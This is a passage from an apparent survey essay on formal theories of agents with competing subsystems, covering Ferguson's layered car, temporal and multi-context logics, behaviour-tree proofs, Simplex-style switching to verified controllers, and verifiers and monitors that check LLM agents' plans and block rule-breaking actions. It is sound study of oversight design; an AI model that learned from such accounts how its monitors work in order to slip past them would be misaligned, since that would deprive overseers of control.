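Even if one translated all three representations into a single language, the car might have no single set of beliefs. When the censor rule deletes obstacle-6 from the reactive layer's input, the planning layer still has a record of the obstacle. An analyst could count anything stored in at least one layer as a belief of the car. The car then believes that there is an obstacle ahead, and the analyst would wrongly expect an emergency swerve. If the analyst counts only what all the layers have stored, the car does not believe in the obstacle,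 yet it may follow a plan that goes around it. To predict what the car does, one has to know which layer has which belief and which layer the arbiter will favour.

Situated-automata theory avoids part of this problem. It can describe what every layer guarantees about the world in the same terms, because K(x, p) applies to a distance, a plan and a list of beliefs alike. But the layers' commands can conflict even when everything they guarantee is true. For example, a kerb can be 0.4 metres away when the route requires a turn towards it.

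### Separating proposals from actions

Temporal logic is a promising way to describe such conflicts. Its statements are true or false of a sequence of states, and it has operators such as "at the next moment", "at some future moment" and "always". In Michael Fisher's language Concurrent METATEM, a programmer gives each agent a specification in this logic, which the system executes directly. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, the system does this by building, step by step, a sequence of states that makes the specification true. If the specification can be satisfied, the agent provably satisfies it. Any number of agents can run at once, and they communicate by broadcasting messages without a common clock.

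One could write the layers of Ferguson's car in this language. A naive attempt fails at once:

- Always, if a kerb is near, the car turns left.
- Always, if the route requires it, the car turns right.
- The car never turns left and right at the same moment.

No sequence of states satisfies these statements if a kerb is near when the route requires a right turn. But the layers only propose turns, so the first two statements can be rewritten to describe proposals. All three can then be true together, and a fourth can describe the arbiter: if the reactive layer proposes a left turn, the car turns left. Each layer becomes one METATEM agent, and the arbiter becomes another.

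Competition between subsystems therefore doesn't prevent a consistent formal description, but there are limits to what one can prove from it. The four statements imply that the car turns left whenever a kerb is near, and no further theorem is needed to guarantee that the program does this. But the METATEM guarantee covers only what the agent can make true. A programmer can specify that the car eventually sends a message and be sure that it will, but whether the car eventually arrives also depends on the traffic. Basic temporal logic also has no measure of duration. "At some future moment" covers both a tenth of a second and an hour, a difference that is critical for a car approaching a wall.

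### Bridge rules between separate logics

Each part of an agent can have its own logic, instead of all the parts being expressed in one. *Using multi-context systems to engineer executable agents*, by Sabater, Sierra and colleagues, divides an agent into units, each with a logic and a set of statements written in it, called the unit's theory. "Bridge rules" connect the units by adding a statement to one unit when others contain particular statements. All units and rules run at the same time, with no central controller. This design seems well suited to layers with different representations.

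Their example is a household robot that hangs pictures. One module manages its goals, another keeps track of its resources, and a third stores plans. The plan library has two units, a communication unit CU and a plan repository S, with one bridge rule, GET_PLAN, between them. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

If CU > ask(Sender, goal(Z)) and S : plan(Z, P), then CU : answer(Sender, goal(Z), P)

Suppose the goal manager wants to know whether the robot can hang a picture. The system then takes these steps:

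1. The goal manager's request arrives in CU, so Z stands for hanging the picture and Sender for the goal manager.
2. The system finds a plan P for hanging pictures in S, so both conditions of the rule hold.
3. It deletes the request from CU. The symbol ">" marks a statement that the rule uses up. The colon after S marks one that stays, so the plan remains in the repository.
4. It adds the answer, which contains the plan, to CU, and other rules pass the answer to the goal manager.

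If the request stayed in CU, the conditions would still hold after step 4, and the module could answer the same request repeatedly. Sabater and colleagues therefore extended their original model to let rules delete statements. They also added delays, so that a rule with a delay of t takes effect t units of time after its condition becomes true, provided the condition still holds throughout. A robot can use such a rule to treat a long silence as a failure.

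Sabater and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that both additions take the model outside ordinary first-order logic and leave it without a fully defined semantics, a complete mathematical account of what its rules mean. In ordinary logic, a conclusion stays proved however many statements one adds, and a premise can be used any number of times. They suggest linear logic, in which a proof can use each premise only once, as a basis for deletion, and temporal logics as a basis for delays.

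Ferguson's censor and suppressor rules do little except delete, and layered agents also depend heavily on timing. The method therefore lost its formal foundation for deletion and timing, the two places where competing layers need one. This shows why a framework that handles communicating units easily can still have trouble with competing ones, though it is not evidence that a formal theory is impossible, since suitable logics may well exist.

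Sabater and colleagues also suggest a way to settle disagreements between modules. In their example, one module asks the others whether the agent should give away a nail. Two modules answer no, with weights of 0.6 and 0.7, and one answers yes, with a weight of 0.3. The communication unit compares the highest weight on each side, 0.7 against 0.3, and accepts the refusal. The rule is precise, but its results depend on weights that the modules assign to their own messages. If the third module had used 0.8, its answer would have won, and the framework doesn't specify what would justify that weight.

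The later version, *Engineering executable agents using multi-context systems* (Sabater, Sierra and colleagues, 2000), estimates how much computation deletion requires. When a rule removes a statement, the agent has to withdraw every conclusion that relied on it. If n conclusions rest on m premises each and the unit contains N statements, a simple method needs up to N × n × m comparisons. For 100 conclusions with five premises each in a unit of 1,000 statements, that is 500,000 comparisons, which matters little for a robot hanging pictures but a good deal for one in traffic. Sabater and colleagues recommend the method mainly for agents that reason in logic and are therefore largely deliberative. They also say their work falls some way short of bridging the gap between the theory and practice of agents.

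### Specifying components, layers and tasks

Other researchers used general specification methods. DESIRE describes an agent as linked components. Z is a notation based on set theory for listing a system's state variables and defining how each operation changes them. One could use Z to specify Ferguson's arbiter exactly, as an operation that takes up to three commands and returns at most one of them. Sabater and colleagues find that METATEM, DESIRE and Z each typically have at least one of three faults: they force a particular view of architecture on the designer, they lack explicit structures for the components and their relationships, or they leave a gap between the specification and the working program. The third fault applies most plainly to Z, because someone usually has to write the program separately and then show that it matches the specification.

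InteRRaP's description is partly formal. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, each of its patterns of behaviour has an activation condition, success and failure conditions, a postcondition, and a body to execute. An analyst can reason about a simple pattern much as STRIPS reasons about an action. But the body may instead call on a higher layer to produce a plan. Whether the postcondition holds then depends on a plan that doesn't exist yet, so the analyst can't establish it from the pattern alone.

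In *Designing and Modelling Situated Agents Systematically*, Prokopenko, Kowalczyk and colleagues start from much simpler agents and add one ability at a time. They used the result to build Cyberoos'98, a team of software agents for simulated robot football. Their simplest useful player has a function that assigns an action to each sensory state. The next kind also has an internal state, which a second function updates. Its action depends on both the internal state and the sensory state.

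The next step is to let the player concentrate on a task, which switches off all behaviours that do not belong to it. This raises the frame problem, an old difficulty in logic about stating what does not change. The designer can write an axiom that a decision to defend starts the task of defending, but it does not follow that the player is still defending a moment later, after its sensors or memory have changed. Prokopenko and colleagues need two more axioms to state that the task continues if there is no new decision, one for changes in the player's internal state and one for changes in what it senses.

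Ferguson's car needs something similar. Its suppressor rule for lane markings depends on whether the car still intends to overtake, so a formal account has to include when that intention begins and ends. But the hierarchy doesn't capture the competition between behaviours, because a function returns exactly one result for each combination of inputs. The designer has to resolve any conflict before writing the function.

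### An architecture as a set of possible machines

All these methods describe particular agents more easily than the architecture those agents share. One can instead define an architecture as a set of state transition systems, each consisting of possible states and the permitted steps between them. For TouringMachines, a state would include the contents of each layer, the sensor buffer and the submitted commands, and a step would be one stage of the timeslice. Every car someone could build on the architecture corresponds to one such system.

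This gives a precise test of whether an agent has a given architecture. The analyst translates each state of the agent's program into the terms of the architecture and checks whether every step the program can take corresponds to a step the architecture permits. Two of Ferguson's cars with different kerb thresholds both pass the same test, but a car whose planning layer sets the wheel angle without going through the arbiter fails it, even if its designer's diagram shows the same three layers. The test could also show that two programs with different names have the same architecture.

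One can also prove that a property holds for every agent with the architecture. The property might be qualitative, such as that no layer ever reads another layer's memory, or quantitative, such as that a message arrives within one timeslice. For TouringMachines, one cannot prove that at most one command survives the suppressor rules, because the framework permits rules that let more than one through. Whether the property holds depends on the particular car, and for a given car it may be easy to check. Each of the three layers either submits a command or does not, which gives eight cases. If the rules also consult 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 8 × 2²⁰, or about 8.4 million, cases, which a computer can check quickly.

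But a property that holds for every agent with a given architecture in every environment has to be fairly weak. To prove anything about whether a car arrives on time, one has to model the traffic as another transition system, and the theorem is then about the car and that traffic together.

An agent built on a large language model fits the same format. Typically, a program sends text to the model and carries out commands that it finds in the replies. An analyst can describe the program exactly but cannot derive the model's reply without running the model, so a general transition system has to allow any reply at any step. The analyst could then prove that the program never executes a command outside an approved list, but not that the agent ever completes a task, because a model that always replied with nonsense would also fit the description. By the standard of situated automata, the text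 of a reply carries hardly any information about the world unless something else in the system ties what the model writes to what is true.

### The description Ferguson already had

The behaviour of Ferguson's cars can be stated exactly without any of this work. The cars ran as Prolog code in fixed timeslices, and their messages carried time stamps. Anyone with the program and a description of the scene could trace what each layer proposed, which control rules fired and which command the car carried out. An operational description of three subsystems competing for control therefore existed in 1992, three years before the survey reported that such architectures seem to defy formalisation.

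Wooldridge and Jennings knew the thesis well; they call its description of the architecture extremely clear and recommend it to readers. So they presumably found an underlying theory missing, rather than an account of the program's steps.

As a description, the Prolog code covers only the cars Ferguson built, and a reader cannot tell from the code alone which details are essential to the architecture and which are accidents of programming. A specification in Z or a set of transition systems would make that distinction. Without the timeslices, the code would not determine the order in which the layers finish. Formal work on the operational level can therefore be worthwhile, but Ferguson could not have predicted from it alone which cars would crash.

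A small calculation shows what would. Let h be Ferguson's conflict detection horizon, counted in half-second timeslices. A car due at a traffic light at time T checks the light at T − 0.5h. If the light turns green at time g, the car avoids a needless stop only if the check comes no earlier than g, so

h ≤ 2(T − g)

A car heading for a wall needs a time b to brake, plus a delay d while the modelling layer's message reaches the planning layer. It stops in time only if 0.5h is at least b + d, so

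h ≥ 2(b + d)

In Ferguson's scenes, T is 9.0 seconds, g is 8.0, b is 0.5, and d is probably also 0.5. With these values, the conditions become h ≤ 2 and h ≥ 2, so 2 is the only horizon that suits both scenes. The conditions agree with all four of Ferguson's runs.

The inequalities also apply when the scene or the design changes. If the light turned green at 8.5 seconds, the first condition would be h ≤ 1, and no horizon would suit both scenes. If the designer then removed the message delay, the second condition would become h ≥ 1, and a horizon of 1 would suit both. The conflict between the two scenes would therefore come partly from how the layers communicate, which is hard to see from a trace of the program.

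These two lines are a fragment of the missing underlying theory. They predict untried cases without anyone having to run the program, and they identify a design feature that matters. They require only a model of one message, one forecast and one feature of the road, not a logic of belief or a formal semantics for the layers.

The fragment is difficult to extend because T is not fixed. If the reactive layer slows the car to avoid an obstacle, the car reaches the light later. Whether it slows depends on which layer the arbiter favours, and the modelling layer's proposals depend on h. With several layers and other moving cars, the quantities in the inequalities depend on the behaviour the inequalities are supposed to predict.

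## Proving one part of an agent and leaving the rest opaque

Designers can avoid the circularity that limits the inequalities for Ferguson's car by proving that one part of an agent has some property whatever the other parts do. Such a proof covers less than a theory of the whole agent, but it is much easier to obtain. Researchers have proved such properties of the decision-making part, the rules that combine the parts, and the switch that takes control away from an untrusted part.

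### Checking what the agent decides

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) studies agents in which a program with beliefs, goals and plans supervises ordinary feedback controllers. One example is a satellite that has to take up a position in a formation. The controllers operate the thrusters, and an "abstraction engine" turns their measurements into beliefs. For instance, a drop in fuel pressure becomes the belief that a thruster is broken.

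A safety property usually says that nothing bad ever happens, which logicians write as □¬bad. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes that". The new property concerns only the program, so they can check it without modelling orbits or engines. They use a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run, and apply it to the satellite's actual code:

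1. They read the code of the abstraction engine to find out which beliefs it can send.
2. They replace the engine, the controllers and the outside world with a generator that sends a random selection of these beliefs after each action.
3. Wherever the generator would choose at random, the model checker follows every choice in turn.

In one test, any of the satellite's three thrusters could break. The checker confirmed that if the satellite always receives a plan when it requests one, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. The check explored 16,609 states and took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds on a laptop. When the thrusters could not break, checks of two similar properties each explored 33 states and took 10 seconds.

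The time grows so quickly because each additional yes-or-no belief can double the number of combinations after every action. With ten such beliefs, there are 1,024 combinations after one action and over a million after two. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to prove that the satellite reaches its position if it can repair its thrusters. They proved this for one breakable thruster, but the problem became too large with three.

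The checker also found mistakes that earlier tests in simulation and on a physical rig had missed. For example, the program had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre.

These results concern only what the agent decides. A satellite with a faulty position sensor could satisfy the property while drifting away, as long as it believed it was in position. Conclusions about the satellite itself require further premises, such as that the sensors are accurate and the manoeuvres work. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method makes these premises explicit. In another example, they prove that a rescue robot searching a grid of nine squares finds a trapped person if its sensors and motors work and the person stays still. Without the last premise the proof fails, because the person might always be in a different square from the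 robot.

The missing premises can come from other proofs. Sarah Loos and colleagues had worked out a formula for a safe distance between cars and used KeYmaera, a theorem-proving system, to prove that cars that keep this distance do not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together the two results rule out a collision, provided the belief is correct and the car brakes when it should.

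None of these agents contains competing layers, because the controllers follow the program's instructions. One could check the planning layer of Ferguson's car in the same way and prove, for example, that it never proposes moving into a lane it believes is occupied. But the proof would cover only that layer's proposals, and the arbiter might discard any of them and use another layer's command instead.

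In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) apply the method to an agent that overrules another subsystem. A robot for inspecting nuclear sites uses standard navigation software that nobody has verified. A separate agent stops the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They model-checked this agent, verified the code that connects it to the robot, and tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory. Their proof does not cover sensor processing, message passing between programs or the safety of the robot as a whole. These omissions matter at such a short distance. For example, a robot that travels at half a metre per second and takes a tenth of a second to respond would cover all 5 centimetres before it started to brake, so it would hit the obstacle even if the agent made the right decision.

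*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same model checker and notes that checking happens before the robot runs, so it does not slow the robot down. Its example property is that the agent eventually believes it has reached its goal, which again is not the same as reaching it.

### Restricting how the parts combine

Ferguson's arbiter is hard to analyse partly because the designer can write almost any rule for choosing between layers. Behaviour trees, by contrast, allow only a few ways of combining parts. Game developers invented them so they could reuse pieces of a character's behaviour, and roboticists later adopted them.

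Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, define a tree by a time step and two functions. If x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, f(x) is the state one time step later when the tree is in control, and r(x) is the tree's report, which is "success", "failure" or "running". The reports divide all possible states into three regions. Larger trees come mainly from two operations:

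- Fallback(T₁, T₂) runs T₂ in the states where T₁ reports failure, and T₁ everywhere else.
- Sequence(T₁, T₂) runs T₂ in the states where T₁ reports success, and T₁ everywhere else.

The result is also a tree with its own f and r, so designers can nest these operations to any depth. In every state exactly one of the two subtrees acts, so their commands never conflict. A third operation runs subtrees in parallel, but Colledanchise and Ögren assume that these subtrees control separate parts of the system.

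Fallbacks can reproduce the textbook version of subsumption. Each behaviour returns "running" when it needs control and "failure" when it does not, but never "success". The designer lists the behaviours in a fallback from highest to lowest priority. Colledanchise and Ögren's example lists stopping if the robot overheats, then recharging if the battery is low, then doing other tasks. The first behaviour in the list that returns "running" gets control, as it would under a fixed ranking.

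The restrictions allow proofs about a combination without full knowledge of its parts. One example uses Sequence(Guarantee Power Supply, Do Other Tasks). The state is the robot's distance from its charger and its battery level, both between 0 and 100, and each time step lasts 10 seconds. Away from the charger, the first subtree reports success while the battery is above 20. At 20 or below, it drives the robot towards the charger, covering 1 unit of distance and using 0.1 units of battery per step, and then keeps it there until the battery is full.

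Colledanchise and Ögren prove that a robot starting with a battery level of at least 15 never runs out of power, whatever the other tasks are, provided that no step of those tasks changes the state by 5 or more. The arithmetic is simple:

1. Away from the charger, the other tasks run only while the battery is above 20, so a single step cannot take it below 15.
2. The first subtree then takes over. The charger is at most 100 units away, so the trip takes at most 100 steps and uses at most 10 units of battery.
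3. The robot therefore arrives with at least 5 units left.

The general theorem requires the first subtree to be "safeguarding". From every state in some starting region, it must avoid the forbidden states and reach success within a limited time. The starting region must also surround the success region with a margin too wide for the other subtree to cross in one step.

The theorem holds whether the second subtree is a planner, a neural network or a faulty program, but only if the first behaves exactly as its equations describe. If a worn motor used 0.2 units of battery per step, a robot that turned back 100 steps from the charger with 15 units left would stop 25 steps short. The theorem also does not guarantee that the other tasks ever get done.

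Another theorem does cover success. A humanoid robot has to walk home, but it may be sitting or lying down. Its tree is Fallback(Walk Home, Sit to Stand, Lie Down to Sit Up), and Colledanchise and Ögren calculate that it gets home within 24 seconds from any starting position, by adding limits of 10, 4 and 10 seconds for the three actions. (The walk is half a metre at 0.1 metres per second, so 5 seconds would be enough for it and 19 for the whole.)

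The theorem requires each recovery action to end in a state from which the preferred action can succeed. The preferred action must then stay in such states until it finishes. Ferguson's car with the 25-degree sensing arc breaks the second condition, because its modelling layer kept undoing the reactive layer's turns. Colledanchise and Ögren concede that their assumption that every basic action succeeds within a fixed time is fairly strong, since their humanoid's grip, for example, is somewhat unreliable.

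For larger trees, a computer can do the checking. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) translate behaviour trees, including some with neural components, into the input language of an existing model checker. The designer can then check statements in temporal logic and generate working code from the same description. They have used the tool with several autonomous robots.

The restricted form also suits trees written by language models. *CommandSwarm* (2026), which generates trees for robot swarms from commands in ordinary language, points out that a program can parse such a tree and reject it if it contains a forbidden action or a syntax error. This check is much weaker than a safety proof. A tree that placed Do Other Tasks before Guarantee Power Supply would pass, but the robot would never check its battery because the other tasks never report success.

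### Proving only the switch

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture for systems in which one controller may be too complicated to verify. That controller runs the system most of the time. A much simpler, verified controller is the backup, and an arbiter determines when to switch to it.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the two kinds of state on which the switch depends. A state is admissible if it violates no safety limit. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

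The arbiter has to act while the state is still recoverable. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the greatest distance the state could move before the next check, and to switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. Suppose a car is at distance D from a wall and travelling at speed v. The simple controller brakes at a rate b, the untrusted one can accelerate at up to A, and the arbiter checks every T seconds. The arbiter should switch when

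D < vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The first two terms add up to the farthest the car could travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the highest speed it could reach by then. At 10 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.1, the arbiter takes over at 11.4 metres. The calculation needs no information about the untrusted controller except that it cannot accelerate faster than A.

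If the designer assumes b = 2.5 to allow for a wet road, the arbiter takes over at 21.8 metres. On a dry road, this is more than 10 metres earlier than necessary, and in a narrow street the better controller might hardly ever be in charge.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to let the untrusted controller keep control for longer in a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed separate recoverable regions for different curvatures of the path, so that the arbiter only has to consider the bends immediately ahead. They also gave the arbiter two verified controllers, a slower one with a larger recoverable region and a faster one with a smaller one. In 1,000 simulated runs for each set-up, they reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds.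 When the arbiter took over, the robot was on average 0.439 metres off its path with both verified controllers available, compared with 0.406 metres with the slower controller alone. The untrusted controller therefore kept control slightly longer, and the robot never strayed a full metre.

In those simulations the arbiter predicted the state one 0.05-second step ahead, as the theory required, but this was not nearly enough on the physical robot. The table adds up the results for three choices of verified controller (slow, fast and both) and three curvatures.

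| Steps predicted ahead | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The number of faults varied between tests, so the counts are not failure rates. But the pattern is clear, probably because the equations behind the proof leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues compensated by making the arbiter look further ahead, and chose how far by experiment, so the guarantee for the real robot depends partly on tests. All three violations at ten steps occurred when both verified controllers were available. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to direct switches to the faster controller during a recovery, so adding a second verified controller brought back some of the difficulty of coordinating subsystems.

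With the prediction set to 12 steps, they gave control to a neural network they had trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the arbiter intervened about once per run, for about a second at most. The arbiter's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and each control cycle allowed 50 milliseconds.

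The arbiter must also decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. Switching too often can cause instability, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the arbiter wait for a minimum period, called the dwell time, before it returns control. This does not delay an emergency response, because the wait applies only to switches back to the untrusted controller.

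Some designs do without a verified reserve controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In its case study, neural networks control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. The checks require extra computation during flight, when there is little time for it.

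Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because engineers can replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using it with them because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems does not make the safety argument independent of the controller. For example, if engineers measure how often the arbiter misjudges a state while one planner is driving, the figure may not apply to a new planner that takes the vehicle into different situations.

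### A language model above checked parts

A language model that books flights or processes refunds also proposes actions that other software can check. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the model write a complete plan first. Before the agent does anything, a program verifier checks that every action meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the organisation's rules.

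One airline rule says that before cancelling a reservation, the agent must have confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. He and colleagues give an example of a faulty plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. Cancel the reservation if the answer is 24 or less, and refuse otherwise.

The plan seems reasonable but never checks whether the passenger has flown. The verifier finds a path that reaches the cancellation without this check, so it rejects the plan and sends the model feedback on what to repair.

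The model may still depart from an approved plan, or fail to produce one that passes every check. A monitor therefore examines each action just before it happens and blocks it if it would break a rule. The model can then use the plan to find an alternative.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four language models. It broke no rules, while the alternatives reached at most 93 per cent compliance. It also completed between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points more tasks than the best alternative, depending on the model and the benchmark. The second result is more informative, because a monitor that blocked every action would also achieve perfect compliance, and the difficulty is in completing tasks while following the rules.

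The perfect score measures compliance only with the rules as He and colleagues formalised them. A language model drafted the formal versions from policy documents and tool descriptions, and people then checked them clause by clause. If they had misread a rule, the system would have enforced the mistake every time.

The monitor in SOTERIA needs no reserve controller, because a blocked cancellation normally leaves the reservation as it was. But blocking every command to a car at 10 metres per second would leave it moving towards the wall. The timing problem is therefore much easier for software agents, though not for language models that direct machines. *GARV* (2026) checks a robot's high-level plan against a map and a description of what each action can cause. It returns either a certificate or a route on which the plan would break a safety rule. The certificate is valid only if the map and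 the description are accurate.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends this arrangement generally, with a generative planner behind checked interfaces, a supervisor and safe fallbacks. He also argues that hybrid agents usually fail because their layers are poorly coordinated, for example when it is unclear which layer has authority, rather than because one layer is faulty. The chapter gives no measurements to support this claim, but the violations on Jäger and colleagues' robot are consistent with it.

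### What Ferguson's car would have to give up

To apply Simplex to Ferguson's car, a designer would have to make the reactive layer the verified controller and let it take over whenever the car neared the edge of its recoverable region. The designer would then have to calculate the kerb threshold from the car's speed and steering instead of choosing half a metre. Inside the region, the planning and modelling layers could continue to compete under any suppressor rules, and the safety proof would still hold.

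But the designer would lose several freedoms. Suppressor rules could not delete the reactive layer's commands during an emergency. The designer would have to remove the censor rule that hides obstacle-6 from that layer, because the layer cannot avoid an obstacle it has no record of. The designer would also have to specify in advance that crossing a lane marking to overtake counts as safe. The proof would need limits on how other vehicles may move, because they can make a recoverable state unrecoverable.

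The car might also never arrive if its route required a tight turn close to a kerb, because the reactive layer could take over at every attempt. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on such switches concerns avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead checks whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

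A designer can therefore prove useful things about an agent with competing subsystems by giving one subsystem absolute authority in defined circumstances, or by ensuring that only one can act at a time. This weakens the broad reading of the 1995 claim, that such architectures cannot be formalised at all. But there is no theory yet of what happens when several subsystems compete on equal terms. The planning and modelling layers in Ferguson's car would still compete this way, and the outcome would largely determine whether the car arrives on time.

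## Whether an agent can be explained without a theory

No theory covers the competition between the planning and modelling layers of Ferguson's car. An engineer with a record of a run can still explain why the car turned left at a particular moment, and for many purposes that may be enough. According to the argument that Wooldridge and Jennings reported in 1995, it is not, because without a good theoretical model "we shall never really understand why it works". They give the argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it needs steps like these:

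1. To understand why an agent works, one must know which features of its design account for its success, and what would happen if those features or the surroundings were different.
2. Only a good theoretical model of the agent or its architecture provides this knowledge.
3. Nobody has such a model of an agent whose subsystems compete for control.
4. So nobody really understands why such an agent works.

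The pair of switched controllers is a small exception to step 3, but most of the dispute is about step 2. If "really" understanding an agent just means understanding it through a theory, step 2 is true by definition, but it doesn't follow that people without a theory are worse off. To be worth arguing about, step 2 has to mean that people without a theory can't answer some question they care about.

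"Why does it work?" can stand for at least three questions:

- Why did the car do this on this occasion?
- Why do cars with these settings regularly do this in scenes of this sort?
- Why does this design suit this kind of task?

### What a trace explains

Ferguson accounts for wall-following by tracing how often each layer took control, and his account is a good test of whether an agent can be explained without a theory. A trace fully explains what the agent did on a single occasion. Ferguson's testbed can also record a person's mouse commands as they drive one of the cars and replay them exactly, so an experimenter can repeat a scene that includes a human driver and change one setting.

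The explanation also applies beyond the two runs it came from. If the suppressor rules favoured the modelling layer over the reactive layer, the agent would turn back immediately after each turn away from the obstacle, whatever the sensing arc, and wall-following would disappear. The explanation lets us predict this without running the program, which is part of what a theory is supposed to do.

But equal control by the two layers does not by itself explain the crash, because the size of the turns, which Ferguson takes for granted, also matters. In the simplified calculation with invented numbers, doubling each reaction to 56 degrees would still leave the two layers winning equally often, but the car with the narrow arc would then head an average of 28 degrees away from the obstacle, the same as the car with the wide arc.

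Ferguson had a better explanation for the result of another experiment, which varied how much error in the car's own heading the modelling layer would tolerate. The car reached its destination in 33 seconds with a tolerance of 40 degrees and in 32 seconds with a tolerance of zero. Ferguson attributes the difference to the car wandering more at the higher tolerance, and so driving farther. From this Ferguson concludes, without testing it, that the tolerance should matter little on a narrow road, where no car can wander much, and more on a wide one.

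The question about tasks is harder. Ferguson justifies separate layers by noting that events in traffic unfold at different speeds. This is a good reason to have layers, but it applies equally to InteRRaP, whose layers hardly compete, so it can't explain what competition contributes. To show that, Ferguson would have needed either a comparison with a car that combined the same layers differently or a theory that made the comparison unnecessary.

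People also explain behaviour by referring to beliefs and wants, without a trace or a theory. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example "Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain". They defend such explanations for complex machines, treating beliefs and wants as tools for describing, explaining and predicting what a system does. They agree with Yoav Shoham that such explanations are pointless for a light switch, because we already have a simpler mechanical account. So although their survey reports the argument for theory, they accept that some useful explanations need no formal model.

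When an agent has competing layers, though, these explanations are least reliable where they are most needed. An observer might say that Ferguson's car turned because it wanted to get around the obstacle. This fits the car with the wide arc and the car with the narrow arc equally well, even though one of them crashes. Ferguson describes a similar ambiguity in a car that runs a red light, which may lack the goal of obeying traffic lights or may rank it below arriving on time. An observer can't tell which from a single run, but someone with the program can look it up.

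Step 2 is therefore false for single occasions and at least partly false for regularities. It is most plausible when the question is why a design suits a kind of task.

### Problems that may have no short theory

Perhaps some agents have no theory to find. In a short essay in *Artificial Intelligence*, the vision researcher David Marr (1977) describes how this could happen. He separates the theory of a computation, which states what a system computes and why, from the algorithms that carry it out. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, has one theory but several algorithms. Some run step by step on a digital computer, and others work in parallel with light and lenses. Marr calls a clean theory of this sort a Type 1 theory.

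Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. A system solves such a problem through many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr's candidate is protein folding. Only a few of the forces on the chain of amino acids matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and they change as the chain folds. A simplified theory has to leave out some forces, and any it leaves out is likely to be crucial at some stage. In 1977 the most promising approach was to simulate all the forces in detail. Marr's guess has held up fairly well. Since 2020 AlphaFold has accurately predicted the final shapes of many proteins, but it is a very large trained neural network, not a short theory of how they fold.

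Ferguson's car looks like a Type 2 case. The reactive layer determines what the car does near a kerb but is irrelevant on an open road, and at a traffic light the outcome may depend on how far ahead the modelling layer looks. If the interaction of the layers is its own simplest description, then there is no underlying theory to find, and the best anyone can do is run the program.

Marr warned against reaching this conclusion too early. Nobody can be sure that a problem lacks a Type 1 theory, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A big program that works can also hide the theory, because the few decisions that matter may lie under what Marr calls a "mound of small administrative decisions", the choices any programmer has to make to get a program running.

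Ferguson's testbed seems to contain a good example. The layers are supposed to run at the same time, but the computer carried out one step at a time, so the testbed imitates simultaneous layers by holding back each message until the next timeslice. This implementation detail is probably the source of the delay d in the condition h ≥ 2(b + d), and so it helps determine whether any one forecast horizon can suit both the traffic light and the wall. A designer who had declared the car a Type 2 case would have had no reason to look for that condition.

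Marr also describes the opposite mistake. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two visual textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. The rule was elegant and usually predicted correctly. But Julesz found patterns that differ in these statistics and still look the same, and Marr thought the true explanation might be a rather untidy collection of processes. A theory that predicts well can therefore still be wrong about how a system works. The same could be true of a neat equation fitted to a few dozen runs of a layered agent.

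Marr's distinction has a serious weakness as a defence of agents without a theory, because it applies to problems, not programs. A messy program may solve a problem that has a clean theory, so TouringMachines being untidy is no evidence that driving lacks one. A Type 2 label also need not apply to every question about a system. The full path of Ferguson's car may have no description shorter than the program, but the question of which horizons avoid both a needless stop and a crash can be answered in two lines. Marr also notes a spectrum between the two types.

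Marr also held programs without a theory to a strict standard. Such a program is interesting only if it works, since that may be its only merit. Marr judged that large programs with neither a theory nor good performance had contributed almost nothing of lasting value. By that standard, Ferguson's handful of scenes would be a weak defence.

Marr's separation of algorithms from the theory of a problem fits layered agents badly. He treats the difference between serial and parallel computation as part of the algorithm, not the theory. That is reasonable for a Fourier transform, where a late answer is still right, but a car's correct decision to brake may be useless if it arrives half a second late. A theory of driving would have to include how much time the car has, so it could not be separated from the choice of algorithm.

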